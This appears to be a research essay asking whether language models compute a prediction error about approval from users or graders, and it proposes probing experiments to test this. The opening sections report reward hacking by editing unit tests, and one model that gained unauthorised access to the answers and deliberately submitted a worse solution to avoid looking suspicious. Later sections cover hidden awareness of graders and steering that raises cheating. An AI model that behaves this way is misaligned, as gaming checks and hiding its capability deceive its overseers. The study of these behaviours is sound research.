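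Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen models' tendency to adopt the style a grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks where the reward depended only on unit tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short programming tasks. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to pursue reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and talked about it more openly, which makes this difference more believable. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models appear to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

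Training on the documents may change more than a model's beliefs, and the researchers had to adjust the procedure many times to get reliable results. If a new model showed no effect, it would be hard to know whether the grader didn't influence its behavior or the model hadn't learned the documents' content. The o3 results also come from a single training run. But every snapshot was trained on the same documents, so a bias in them can't easily explain why the effect grew.

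### Graders that nobody has mentioned

Some models write about how someone will judge their work. On tasks designed to bring this out, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 snapshots reasoned about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts. They also describe a case from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Here the model predicted how an audience would react and changed its submission as a result. But the prediction appeared in its written reasoning, and a single case is little evidence of how often models do this.

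Models can also represent a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues summarise a finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). Anthropic monitored the model's activations during reinforcement learning and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Linear probes on Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were harder. This distinction grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered against the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

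The Opus finding shows that the model is aware of a grader, but not that it estimates what the grader will say. The Fable finding goes further. If suppressing the representation lowers the model's reward, the model was probably using it to predict what would score well. But steering may instead have made the model worse at its tasks in general, as zeroing Xu and colleagues' value neurons may have done. Steering by the same amount in random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

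Anthropic's findings also fit with the higher value readings that Jiang and colleagues saw when a prompt mentioned an evaluator. In both cases, activations change when the model has reason to think that someone will score its work. But success is more likely in environments where cheating is easy, so a probe that separates them from environments where cheating is hard could be tracking expected success without representing the grader.

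### After the verdict

Gemma's distress under repeated rejection is the clearest example of a model reacting to a judgment of its answers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models ordinary questions and unsolvable number puzzles, and rejected every answer. Another model then scored each response for frustration from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete breakdown).

More than 70% of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reached a score of 5 or higher after eight turns of an impossible puzzle, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. At the extreme, it gave up on the puzzle and wrote in capitals that it was breaking down.

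Gemma's frustration rose over several turns, whereas a reaction driven by prediction error should be strongest at first and fade as rejection becomes expected. For example, if a model starts with an expected approval of 0.8 and halves its estimate after each rejection, the errors are −0.8, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1. A falling estimate of approval or a running count of failures would fit the rise better. An error signal is still possible, because the model's estimate might rise again with each new attempt, or the frustration might build up from many separate errors.

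Soligo and colleagues also have some evidence on whether Gemma is just imitating frustrated people. They had several models continue responses that began neutrally. The version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text became highly frustrated in 2% of cases, and the version trained as an assistant did so in 6%. The assistant versions of two other models never did. Learning to predict human text can therefore explain some of the distress, but later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other models.

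The distress was easy to remove. Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses cut the share of highly frustrated ones from 35% to 0.3%, and frustration also fell on other kinds of questions. Measurements of Gemma's activations suggest that the training also suppressed negative emotion internally. Reassuring messages worked less well, lowering average frustration from 4.3 to 2. Some told the model that finding a solution and proving that none exists were "both wins", which should raise expected approval. But others told it that it was naturally calm, so we can't tell whether the change in expected approval caused the improvement.

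Claude shows a similar pattern with an automated grader. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one transcript, the "desperate" vector was fairly inactive at first, then rose when the tests failed and again after another failure. It was most active as the model considered a solution that would work only on the kind of input in the tests. When this trick passed the tests, the activation dropped.

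Steering showed that the "desperate" vector affects behaviour. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with slight steering against the vector to about 70% with slight steering toward it. As expected, the signal rises after the grader reports a failure and falls after a pass. But here too, the response grew stronger with repeated failures, so it looks more like an estimate of how badly things are going than a prediction error.

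When a user called Claude "basically perfect", the "happy" and "jubilant" vectors were less active in the finished model than in the version before assistant training, and "uneasy" and "troubled" were more active. The finished model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Anthropic's training may have discouraged it from returning flattery. The readings come from just before the reply, so they may reflect the tone of the coming reply rather than how the model processed the compliment. Either way, a researcher who assumed that praise always produces a positive signal could misread this model.

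None of these experiments keeps the verdict the same while changing how likely it seemed to the model. Soligo and colleagues varied the user's tone, from neutral to aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic, but a harsher rejection is a worse outcome and not necessarily a less expected one. Comparing rejections across their different questions comes closer to the right test. A model that names the capital of France should predict little chance of being told it is wrong, while a model that has failed to solve an impossible puzzle may already predict rejection. The first rejection should then produce a larger prediction error on the geography question than on the puzzle. But the puzzle also gives the model far more reason to write about its own failure, so a difference in frustration between the two would not isolate the effect of surprise.

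## What would a prediction error about approval look like?

To test whether a model's response to a verdict depends on its prediction, we need a number for expected approval. The formulas for value and TD error give one if we replace reward with the audience's reaction.

### Expected approval and its error

Let s be the conversation up to some token, and let r be the audience's reaction, with 1 for approval and 0 for its absence. Expected approval, A(s), is the value of s under this reward. The approval prediction error is then the usual TD error:

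δ = r + γA(s′) − A(s)

If γ is 1 and the conversation ends when the audience reacts, A(s) is the probability of approval, given the text so far and what the model is likely to write next. Nothing follows the reaction, so A(s′) is 0 and the error is r − A(s). The table compares this error with a simple praise detector and surprise when a user replies either "Thanks" or "No".

| Expected approval | Reaction | Approval prediction error | Praise detector | Surprise |
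|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Thanks | +0.2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | No | −0.8 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 0.2 | Thanks | +0.8 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 0.2 | No | −0.2 | 0 | 0.22 |

The praise detector gives the same reading for both thank-yous, but the error is four times as large for the unlikely one. This difference is easy to miss across many conversations. If both levels of expectation are equally common and accurate, the praise detector's correlation with the error is 0.8, so a feature could correlate strongly with the error without depending on expectations.

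*Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem* (Will, Rutledge and colleagues, 2017) tested a close human equivalent of the four cases. Its 40 participants believed that 184 strangers had judged their online profiles. The strangers were in four groups that approved 85%, 70%, 30% or 15% of the time, and participants knew only how the groups ranked. Self-esteem rose most after approval from the 15% group and fell most after disapproval from the 85% group, which fits prediction errors of +0.85 and −0.85. But expectations had a fairly small effect. Changes in self-esteem had a correlation of 0.18 with approval and, after controlling for approval, −0.06 with expectations. In a language model too, the response to the reaction itself could easily hide a small adjustment for the expected reaction.

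People do not always show what they think, so r may be hidden. *UPSHIFT* (2026) uses people's follow-up messages to adapt a model to them. It treats a user's satisfaction as something no program can observe, though the next message gives indirect evidence about it. The message is then a new state, not the reward itself. If a curt "ok" lowers the estimated chance that the user is satisfied from 0.8 to 0.6, the error is −0.2.

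*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of simulated users for role-playing chatbots, contains nearly all the parts of this calculation. A language model reads a user's profile and gives the probability pₖ that the user would rate a reply k, for each k from 1 to 5. The expected rating is Σ k·pₖ. The researchers use the prompt both with and without the user's next message. If the expected rating were 4.1 without the message and 2.8 with it, the difference of −1.3 would be an approval prediction error. This shows that the quantity is easy to calculate on request, but not that a model calculates it unprompted.

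The errors also change if the conversation continues. Suppose the model expects 0.8 from this reaction and 0.8 from the next, for a total of 1.6, and the user responds with a complaint, which scores 0. If the complaint makes the next answer likely to fail too, with an expected approval of 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1. If it explains exactly what the user wants, the next answer's expected approval might rise to 0.95, and the error would be −0.65. Useful complaints may be common, since *UPSHIFT* assumes that people's follow-ups are, on average, attempts to get a response they will like better.

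### Errors before anyone reacts

Expected approval can change while the model is still writing. Suppose a model drafts comments on a user's poem, with an expected approval of 0.5, and then replaces a blunt sentence with a kinder one. If this raises expected approval to 0.8, the prediction error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, although the user has not read anything yet. The user's reaction then adds an error of only +0.2 if they like the comments, or −0.8 if they don't.

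The rewrite causes a prediction error only if the earlier estimate didn't already account for it. If the model was certain to find the kinder sentence, its expected approval should have been 0.8 from the start. If it was equally likely to write a sentence worth 0.8 or one worth 0.2, the estimate of 0.5 was right, and errors of +0.3 and −0.3 were equally likely. Errors from accurate estimates average zero, so a feature that rises at every kind sentence, even predictable ones, more likely tracks kindness than approval error.

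Other events can have the same effect. When a coding agent reads that all its tests have passed, its expected approval might rise from 0.4 to 0.9, a prediction error of +0.5, before any person or grader has seen the code.

For many audiences, a model could register only these early errors. In preference training, the model normally doesn't read the grader's score, and a user's click on a thumbs-up button usually doesn't enter the conversation either. Researchers who looked for approval errors only while the model reads users' replies would miss any that occur while it is writing for a grader.

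### Which tokens to look at

An estimate of approval could appear as soon as the model has read the request, and it should change as the model writes the answer. The estimate should be most accurate at the answer's last token, because the model's own choices no longer add uncertainty.

A prediction error should appear at each token that changes the estimate of approval, so one reaction can cause several errors. Suppose expected approval is 0.8 and the user replies, "Thanks, but this is wrong." The estimate might rise to 0.95 at "Thanks", drop to 0.3 at "but", and reach 0 at "wrong". The errors are then +0.15, −0.65 and −0.3, which add up to −0.8. Measuring only at "Thanks" would give an error with the wrong sign, and measuring only at "wrong" would capture just −0.3 of the −0.8 total.

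Between such tokens, expected approval should persist while the error returns to about zero. Psychologists have asked whether self-esteem is more like the expected approval or the error. *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval* (Low, Hopper and colleagues, 2022) favours the change in approval over its level.

### Axioms for any prediction error

We can't directly observe how much approval a model predicted, or how much more value it assigns to a thank-you than to a shrug. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they study rewards such as juice and money. They usually assume one formula for reward and another for learning, calculate the prediction errors that would follow, and look for brain activity that correlates with them. Caplin and Dean (2008) simulated such an experiment in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*. The calculated errors, the errors under a different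 learning rule, and the rewards themselves were highly correlated, so brain activity that matched one would have matched all three.

The two economists developed an alternative, which they also present in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (2008). They ask whether a signal could be a prediction error under any definition of reward and expectation, and derive three axioms that it must satisfy if so. Talmi and colleagues took their requirements from these axioms. Let D(z, p) be the size of the signal when someone receives prize z from lottery p, where a lottery is a set of prizes with their probabilities. In a conversation, the prize is the reaction, and the lottery is the set of possible reactions with how likely each seemed beforehand.

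| Axiom | Formal statement | For a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent prize dominance | If D(z, p) > D(z′, p), then D(z, p′) > D(z′, p′) | If thanks give a higher reading than a complaint when approval was likely, they also do when it was unlikely |
| Coherent lottery dominance | If D(z, p) > D(z, p′), then D(z′, p) > D(z′, p′) | If thanks give a higher reading when approval was unlikely than when it was likely, so does a complaint |
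| No surprise equivalence | D(z, z for certain) = D(z′, z′ for certain) | Thanks that were certain to come and a complaint that was certain to come give the same reading |

Dean's (2010) lecture *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience* translates the axioms into a graph of the signal against the probability of the better prize, with one line for each prize. The lines must not cross, they must slope in the same direction, and their endpoints must match. The approval prediction error meets all three conditions. Its lines are 1 − A for approval and −A for disapproval, which are parallel and both slope down. Their endpoints match because the approval line is 0 when approval was certain (A = 1) and the disapproval line is 0 when approval was impossible (A = 0).

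The axioms only compare readings as higher, lower or equal, so a researcher doesn't need to know whether a thank-you is worth 1 or 50 to the model. When there are only two prizes, any signal that satisfies all three axioms counts as a prediction error under some definition of reward and expectation. With more prizes, Caplin and Dean need further axioms. Even then, a signal that satisfies them all need not equal reward minus expectation.

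The axiom a signal violates helps to show what the signal tracks. A signal that tracks only the reward violates the no-surprise-equivalence axiom, because it is higher for a certain win than for a certain loss. A signal that tracks only surprise satisfies that axiom but violates the other two. It is higher for a win than for a loss when the chance of winning was 1%, and lower when the chance was 99%, so the lines for wins and losses cross.

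The responses to praise and to complaints need separate checks, like those for wins and losses in Talmi and colleagues' study. Comparing only the average responses would not distinguish a prediction error from a praise detector. At any given expectation A, the two errors differ by (1 − A) − (−A) = 1, so expectation cancels out, and a praise detector gives the same difference.

*Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) applied the axioms to brain scans. Twelve people played lotteries with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning $5, and lost $5 otherwise. Over 2,975 trials, activity in the nucleus accumbens, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied all three axioms. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no definition of reward and expectation could make it a reward prediction error.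 A region passes the third axiom if the researchers find no difference between certain wins and certain losses, and noisy data make that result more likely. But noise alone would not produce the differences that the other two axioms require.

Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the insula responds to how striking an outcome is. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* supports a similar view. The region responded more strongly to outcomes that had been uncertain than to those that had been certain, whether or not a liquid arrived and whether it tasted good or bad.

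Conversations fit the axioms less well than lotteries do. Caplin and Dean assume that a prize is worth the same whichever lottery it comes from, but "not bad" from a harsh critic may be higher praise than "wonderful" from someone who says it to everyone. Testing no surprise equivalence also requires outcomes that are certain in advance, which are rare in conversation. Will and colleagues' experiment could not test it because their groups' approval rates ranged from 15% to 85%. Li and colleagues' announcements did make some outcomes certain, but those outcomes were points, not approval. An automated grader with a simple rule would make approval certain. If it accepts any answer under 50 words and rejects the rest, a model that can count the words can predict every verdict.

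### Signals that could pass for it

In ordinary conversations, at least five simpler signals would tend to rise and fall with approval or with the error in predicting it. Each behaves differently from that error in some situation.

| Lookalike | Observation that separates it from an approval error |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's message | The same thank-you follows an answer that was likely to please and one that wasn't. The sentiment is equal, but the errors differ. |
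| Next-token surprise | An unlikely thank-you and an equally unlikely complaint cause equal surprise, but the errors have opposite signs. |
| Confidence of being correct | A user rejects an answer that is plainly right. Confidence can stay high, but the error is negative. |
| The model's own emotional tone | Instructions fix the tone of every reply. The tone no longer depends on the reaction, but the error does. |
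| A fixed belief about what the user wants | The same user gets a comforting answer or a blunt one. The belief is the same, but expected approval differs. |

Sentiment and approval can also differ within a single message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), a study of detecting dissatisfied users, points out that satisfaction depends on whether the response met the person's needs. A user might send a sad message that still expresses approval of the answer, such as "My father died on Sunday, and your eulogy said everything I wanted to say."

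A feature that combines sentiment and surprise is much harder to rule out than one that tracks either alone. If its size followed surprise and its sign followed sentiment, its values in the four cases would be +0.22, −1.61, +1.61 and −0.22. These values rank in the same order as the errors, and the feature satisfies all three axioms. With only two possible reactions, it is just the error on a stretched scale.

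Ratings with more than two levels can separate prediction error from surprise and sentiment. Suppose one user gives 4 or 5 stars with equal probability, and another gives 1 or 5. Five stars from either user cause the same surprise (0.69 nats) and express the same sentiment. But the first user's average is 4.5 and the second's is 3, so the prediction errors are +0.5 for the first and +2 for the second.

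To distinguish confidence from expected approval, the test needs a question on which the user's opinion is poor evidence, such as simple arithmetic. If a doctor rejects a model's medical advice, the model has good reason to become less confident, so confidence and expected approval should both fall, and the test can't separate them.

Timing can also distinguish an approval error from emotional tone. An approval error should appear while the model reads the user's reaction. In Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, the emotion readings just before the reply matched the reply's tone, so a signal that appears only at that point is more likely to be part of preparing an apology or a cheerful answer.

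A user's reaction may change the model's estimate of what that user likes. If a user unexpectedly complains that an answer is too long, the estimate may shift toward short answers while the prediction error is negative. An unexpected "Thanks for all the detail" could shift the estimate just as far toward long answers, but the error would also change sign, so comparing these reactions can't separate the two. A better comparison uses two users whose tastes are equally uncertain, where one complains that the answer is too long and the other that it is too short. The estimates then shift in opposite directions, while both errors are negative.

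### Whose approval?

The definition assumes a single audience, but a model often has several. A user may want agreement, a grader may reward accuracy, and a bystander, such as the recipient of an email the model is drafting, may want something else. Suppose a model replaces a flattering answer with an honest one. The user's expected approval falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the grader's rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Separate estimates would give errors of −0.5 and +0.7, but a single estimate of total approval would give an error of +0.2, which hides the conflict.

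Separate estimates are also useful because evidence about one audience may not help much in predicting another's reaction. A user's complaint should lower expected approval from that user, but not from a grader with a different standard. Højmark and colleagues' models could act on a grader's preferences even when users preferred the opposite, which would be difficult with a single estimate of approval. The audiences' reactions also reach the model at different times, if at all.

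In the best-fitting model of Will and colleagues' data, participants kept a separate expectation for each of four groups of strangers, but the errors from all four fed into the same measure of self-esteem. A language model could similarly keep a separate expectation for each audience and have one general signal for approval going better or worse than expected.

The signal might also track approval of someone else. In a control experiment, Will and colleagues found that the changes in self-esteem were specific to judgments of the participants themselves. Language models need the same control, because in Demircan and colleagues' grid task, Llama's features appeared to follow the TD errors of programs whose moves Llama was only predicting. If a model reads a forum thread in which a stranger unexpectedly praises another person's answer, an error signal might respond to that praise too. A signal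 about the model's own reception should respond much more strongly when the praise is for an answer the model wrote.

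## How could such a signal be detected?

No published study appears to have tested a language model directly for an approval prediction error. The closest work trains probes to estimate how satisfied a user is or how good an answer is. In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 700 conversations from live use that experts had rated from 1 to 5. They added a request for a score to each conversation, filled in a high score in one copy and a low score in another, and predicted the expert rating from the difference between the activations for the two copies. The predictions agreed with the experts at 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores written out by Qwen3-Max, a larger commercial model, reached 0.73. Sun and colleagues caution that the method depends on feedback in the conversation itself, so the probe may partly be detecting thank-yous and complaints.

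Other probes measure the quality of an answer. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, read answer quality from the activations of a model asked to rate the answer. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, distinguished answers that people preferred from ones they rejected. None of these studies varied how likely approval seemed beforehand, so their results can't be used to distinguish an approval-prediction error from a signal that only detects praise.

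The methods for a direct test exist, but in separate studies. The procedure proposed here combines them, and nobody seems to have run it as a whole.

### Eight kinds of conversation

Suppose a user says which city they think is the capital of Australia and asks the model to confirm it. The model answers "Canberra" (correct) or "Sydney" (wrong), and the user replies "Thanks" or "No". Two opinions, two answers and two reactions make eight conversations. The expected approval values in the table are invented.

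| Answer | User's opinion | Expected approval | Error after "Thanks" | Error after "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canberra | Sydney | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Sydney | Sydney | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Sydney | Canberra | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

The researchers write the reactions themselves, so the wording is identical in every row. Each opinion and each answer appears equally often with high and low expected approval. A signal that tracks only what the user believes, or only what the model said, would therefore not differ on average between high and low expected approval.

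A test for such a signal has to vary correctness, because a model may have information about its mistakes before anyone reacts. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe of a model's activations after a wrong answer, but before a request to check it, predicted whether the model would flag the error with an AUROC of 0.892. The model then changed 97% of the wrong answers it flagged, but only 27% of those it endorsed. A complaint about a wrong answer may therefore only confirm information already in the activations.

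Agreement is still a confound, because in all eight conversations expected approval is high exactly when the model agrees with the user. A signal for agreement would therefore look like a signal for expected approval. To separate the two, some users should ask the model to catch their mistakes, so that they are likely to approve when it disagrees with them. Other users could give no opinion and instead have a history of approving or disapproving of the model's answers. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem* used groups of raters who approved of participants 87%, 67%, 33% or 13% of the time. With a language model, the conversation could begin with eight earlier exchanges in which the user approved of either seven answers or only one.

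A study of approval should also include at least three levels of expectation, because a difference between only two can be mistaken for a prediction error. Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026), in *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, measured sweating, pupil size, heartbeat and breathing while people expected electric shocks. In data from 264 people, all four measures distinguished a missing shock that had been 50% likely from one that had never been likely. But when 29 more people faced shocks with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance, none of the measures rose or fell steadily with the probability. They responded strongly to the shock itself but failed the test for a prediction error.

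### Measuring expected approval

The 0.8 and 0.2 in the table need to come from measurements. Researchers can stop each conversation after the answer, collect many possible replies, and calculate the share that approve. With n replies, the standard error of that share is √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the chance of approval. For 40 replies and an even chance of approval, this is about 0.08, and halving it takes 160 replies.

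An error of 0.08 hardly matters when the levels are 0.8 and 0.2, but it matters more in ordinary conversations, where expected approval may vary much less. If the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.1 around an average of 0.5, this error would shrink the estimated effect of expectation to about 62% of its real size.

Researchers could take the replies from recorded conversations, but each conversation contains only one reply at any given point, so they would have to pool similar conversations. They would also have to infer approval from what the user wrote. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) had a language model rate users' satisfaction, then had people check the ratings by looking for thanks or complaints in the user's next message. The people agreed with the model's ratings in over 87% of cases.

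Simulated users can reply as often as needed, but if another model rates how approving each reply is, a single rating may be unreliable. Girrbach and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the same answers ten times, and even the most consistent one gave its most common rating less than 80% of the time. Averaging all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, removes this randomness.

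All of this measures how users would react, but a prediction error also depends on the reaction the model predicts. In the self-esteem study, participants with low self-esteem predicted less often than other participants that they would be liked, and their predictions did not change significantly during the experiment. Their prediction errors would have differed from those of someone who knew the true rates of being liked.

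The researchers should therefore also have the tested model write the user's next message. The probabilities it gives to "Thanks" and "No" are its forecast of the user's reaction, provided later training has not made it bad at writing as a user. Where this forecast differs from the simulated users' reactions, an approval error should track the forecast rather than those reactions.

### Finding a candidate without creating one

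A linear probe trained to predict r − A, the reaction minus expected approval, could succeed even if the network never computes that difference. If the activations contain the reaction in one direction and the earlier expectation in another, the probe can do the subtraction itself.

It is safer to train the probe only on conversations where expected approval is about 0.5, so that the labels reflect the reaction and not the expectation. A praise detector and an approval error would look the same in those conversations, but testing the probe where expected approval is 0.2 or 0.8 shows which one it resembles. Researchers could also start with signals that other studies found without using approval, such as the features that Demircan and colleagues matched to TD errors in games.

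The test conversations should involve new topics and new audiences. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) splits its data by user, so no user appears in both training and test. Without such a split, a probe could learn to recognise people who nearly always say thanks.

### Separating the reaction from the expectation

The main analysis fits each candidate's readings with

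reading = c + b₁r + b₂A + b₃k

where r is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, A is expected approval before the reaction, and k is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an approval error, b₁ is positive and b₂ is equally large but negative. For a praise detector, b₂ is 0. Fitting r − A as a single variable would hide this difference, because a praise detector also correlates strongly with r − A.

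The two coefficients can also be used to test no surprise equivalence, the axiom that all fully expected outcomes should give the same reading. For the same answer, the reading is higher by b₁ + b₂ when thanks were certain than when a complaint was certain, so the axiom holds only if b₁ + b₂ = 0. The test extrapolates to certainty, so conversations with nearly certain reactions would make it much stronger.

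Here are invented readings for three candidate signals:

| Answer | Expected approval | Reaction | Signal X | Signal Y | Signal Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | Thanks | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.8 | No | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Correct | 0.2 | Thanks | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.2 | No | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | Thanks | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | No | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
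| Wrong | 0.2 | Thanks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | No | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The fitted coefficients are:

| | Signal X | Signal Y | Signal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction (b₁) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected approval (b₂) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer (b₃) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Signal X behaves like an approval error, and signal Y behaves like a praise detector. Signal Z looks like confidence in the answer, and it falls a little when the user objects.

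Signal Z also shows why all eight conversations are necessary. Tests of sycophancy often compare an honest answer that the user won't like with a false one that they will. A researcher who used only those conversations would have the four rows where a correct answer has low expected approval or a wrong answer has high expected approval. For signal Z, fitting only r and A to these rows gives b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = −0.83. Both coefficients have the right sign for an approval error, although the signal doesn't respond to expectation at all.

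An approval error is higher for unexpected thanks than for expected thanks, but lower for an unexpected complaint than for an expected one. The signs are therefore easy to get wrong if the data record whether each reaction was expected instead of how likely approval was. Talmi and colleagues recorded how likely each outcome was, so they looked for opposite slopes for wins and losses, whereas a signal with the same slope for both would track surprise.

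Real results will probably be less clear. A candidate might have a b₁ of 1 and a b₂ of −0.2, perhaps because the direction mixes a praise detector with an error signal. With half the conversations at 0.8 and half at 0.2, detecting that b₂ as reliably as b₁ would take about 70 times as many conversations. Even with a perfect error signal, detecting b₂ would take nearly three times as many.

In 2002 the neuroscientist Clay Holroyd proposed that more surprising results produce larger brain responses, but his experiment did not find that the odds of a result had the expected effect. He told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a replication two decades later showed the experiment had lacked statistical power. A study of language models that finds no effect of expectation should therefore report how small an effect it could have detected.

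### Does the model use the signal?

A candidate signal could pass these tests without affecting what the model does. Before editing activations, the researchers should check that the model shows some behaviour that the signal could explain. For example, the model might revise its next answer more after an unexpected complaint than after an expected one.

If the model revises more after an unexpected complaint than after an expected one, researchers can remove the candidate direction while the model reads the reaction and check whether this difference shrinks. The model should still be able to report that the user was unhappy. Otherwise, the removal may have just hidden the complaint. Researchers can also test steering by shifting the activations after an expected complaint by the amount that normally separates it from an unexpected one, then checking whether the model revises more. Both tests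 need random directions of the same size for comparison. Researchers should run both, since steering and removal gave different results in Li and colleagues' maze.

A removal test also needs a control task that should not depend on the signal. Xu and colleagues used factual recall as the control for mathematics. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 roughly halved accuracy on MATH500, but accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed much less, from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%. This is some evidence that zeroing the neurons did not damage the model generally. For an approval signal, the equivalent control would be questions that no user has reacted to.

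Even a good probe may be a poor tool for steering. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found directions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that separate tests from ordinary use. They instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along these directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a prompt that suggested the model was in ordinary use recovered 83%.

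Changing the text could also help distinguish an error signal for approval from a praise detector. Researchers could adapt the announcement in Li and colleagues' maze by telling the model in advance that the user will dislike the answer. Because the model would expect the complaint, an error signal should hardly respond to it, while a praise detector still should.

### Before and after preference training

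If preference training creates an approval error, the signal should be weak or absent before that training. A probe that can read preferences in the finished model isn't enough evidence, because the information may have been there before. Galatolo and Beloucif found that preferred and rejected answers already had different average activations in models that had only learned to predict text. Later training increased the distance between the averages by up to 40%, but probes were mostly about as accurate before it as after. A more useful test is whether preference training makes b₂ more negative relative to b₁.

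Researchers should fit the candidate signal separately at each checkpoint. Xu and colleagues found that the value neurons before and after reinforcement learning only partly overlapped, and they warn that probes may need refitting when a model changes substantially. A signal that seems to appear during training might have been present earlier in other neurons.

Another copy of the model should go through the same training with preferences assigned at random. If b₂ changes just as much in that copy, the change probably comes from the extra training rather than from learning what people like. Galatolo and Beloucif used random labels this way as a baseline for training.

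### Models trained to please

A null result may mean that the signal is absent or that the method can't detect it. Højmark and colleagues checked their test of reward-seeking on models they had trained to please a particular party. A test for approval errors needs similar positive controls.

The control model should have to compare a user's reaction with its own forecast, because a model trained only to please users could learn to flatter everyone without predicting anything. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) offers a starting point. Its models show a simulated user a draft and a written prediction of the user's reply, and then the user replies. Training improved these predictions in mathematics, coding and writing. Researchers could add a reward for changing approach only when the reply is worse than predicted. The model would then need something like an approval error, and its written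 predictions would record what it expected each time.

If the procedure finds no error signal in this model, a negative result in an ordinary chatbot means little. Finding one would show that the method can work, but an ordinary model might represent approval errors in a form that is harder to detect. A control model that learned to respond to praise regardless of how likely the praise was would also help. The procedure should classify that model's signal as a praise detector rather than an error signal.

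### Probes that learn the labels

A probe with enough parameters can memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe can only learn by memorising.

| Probe | Accuracy on real parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
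| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% |

The gap between the two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the largest one. High accuracy from the largest probe is therefore weak evidence about the network. Xu and colleagues' value probe has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so this control would be especially useful there.

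Each user could get a random label that stays the same in all their conversations. If a probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, it may be recognising users. A second control comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting more than position. An approval study could shuffle reactions among conversations of the same length and topic.

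### Cues in the text

The text shows the user's reaction and often the reasons to expect it. Researchers should therefore train another predictor on the text alone, without activations. Villuri and colleagues found that a few features of the answer text could predict correctness as well as probes, and the same could easily be true of approval.

The model may still have an approval error even if the text predictor does as well as the activations. Everything the model knows about this user comes from the text, so a good enough predictor could work out the error too. But the probe might be relying on a superficial cue. The best way to check is to test the candidate on users whose expected approval depends on a different kind of evidence. A candidate found with users who state an opinion should also work with users who have a track record or who ask for corrections.

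### Simulated users who think like the model

A simulated user may like the same answers as the model under test, especially if the same model plays both parts. Expected approval would then be hard to separate from the model's own view of what is good.

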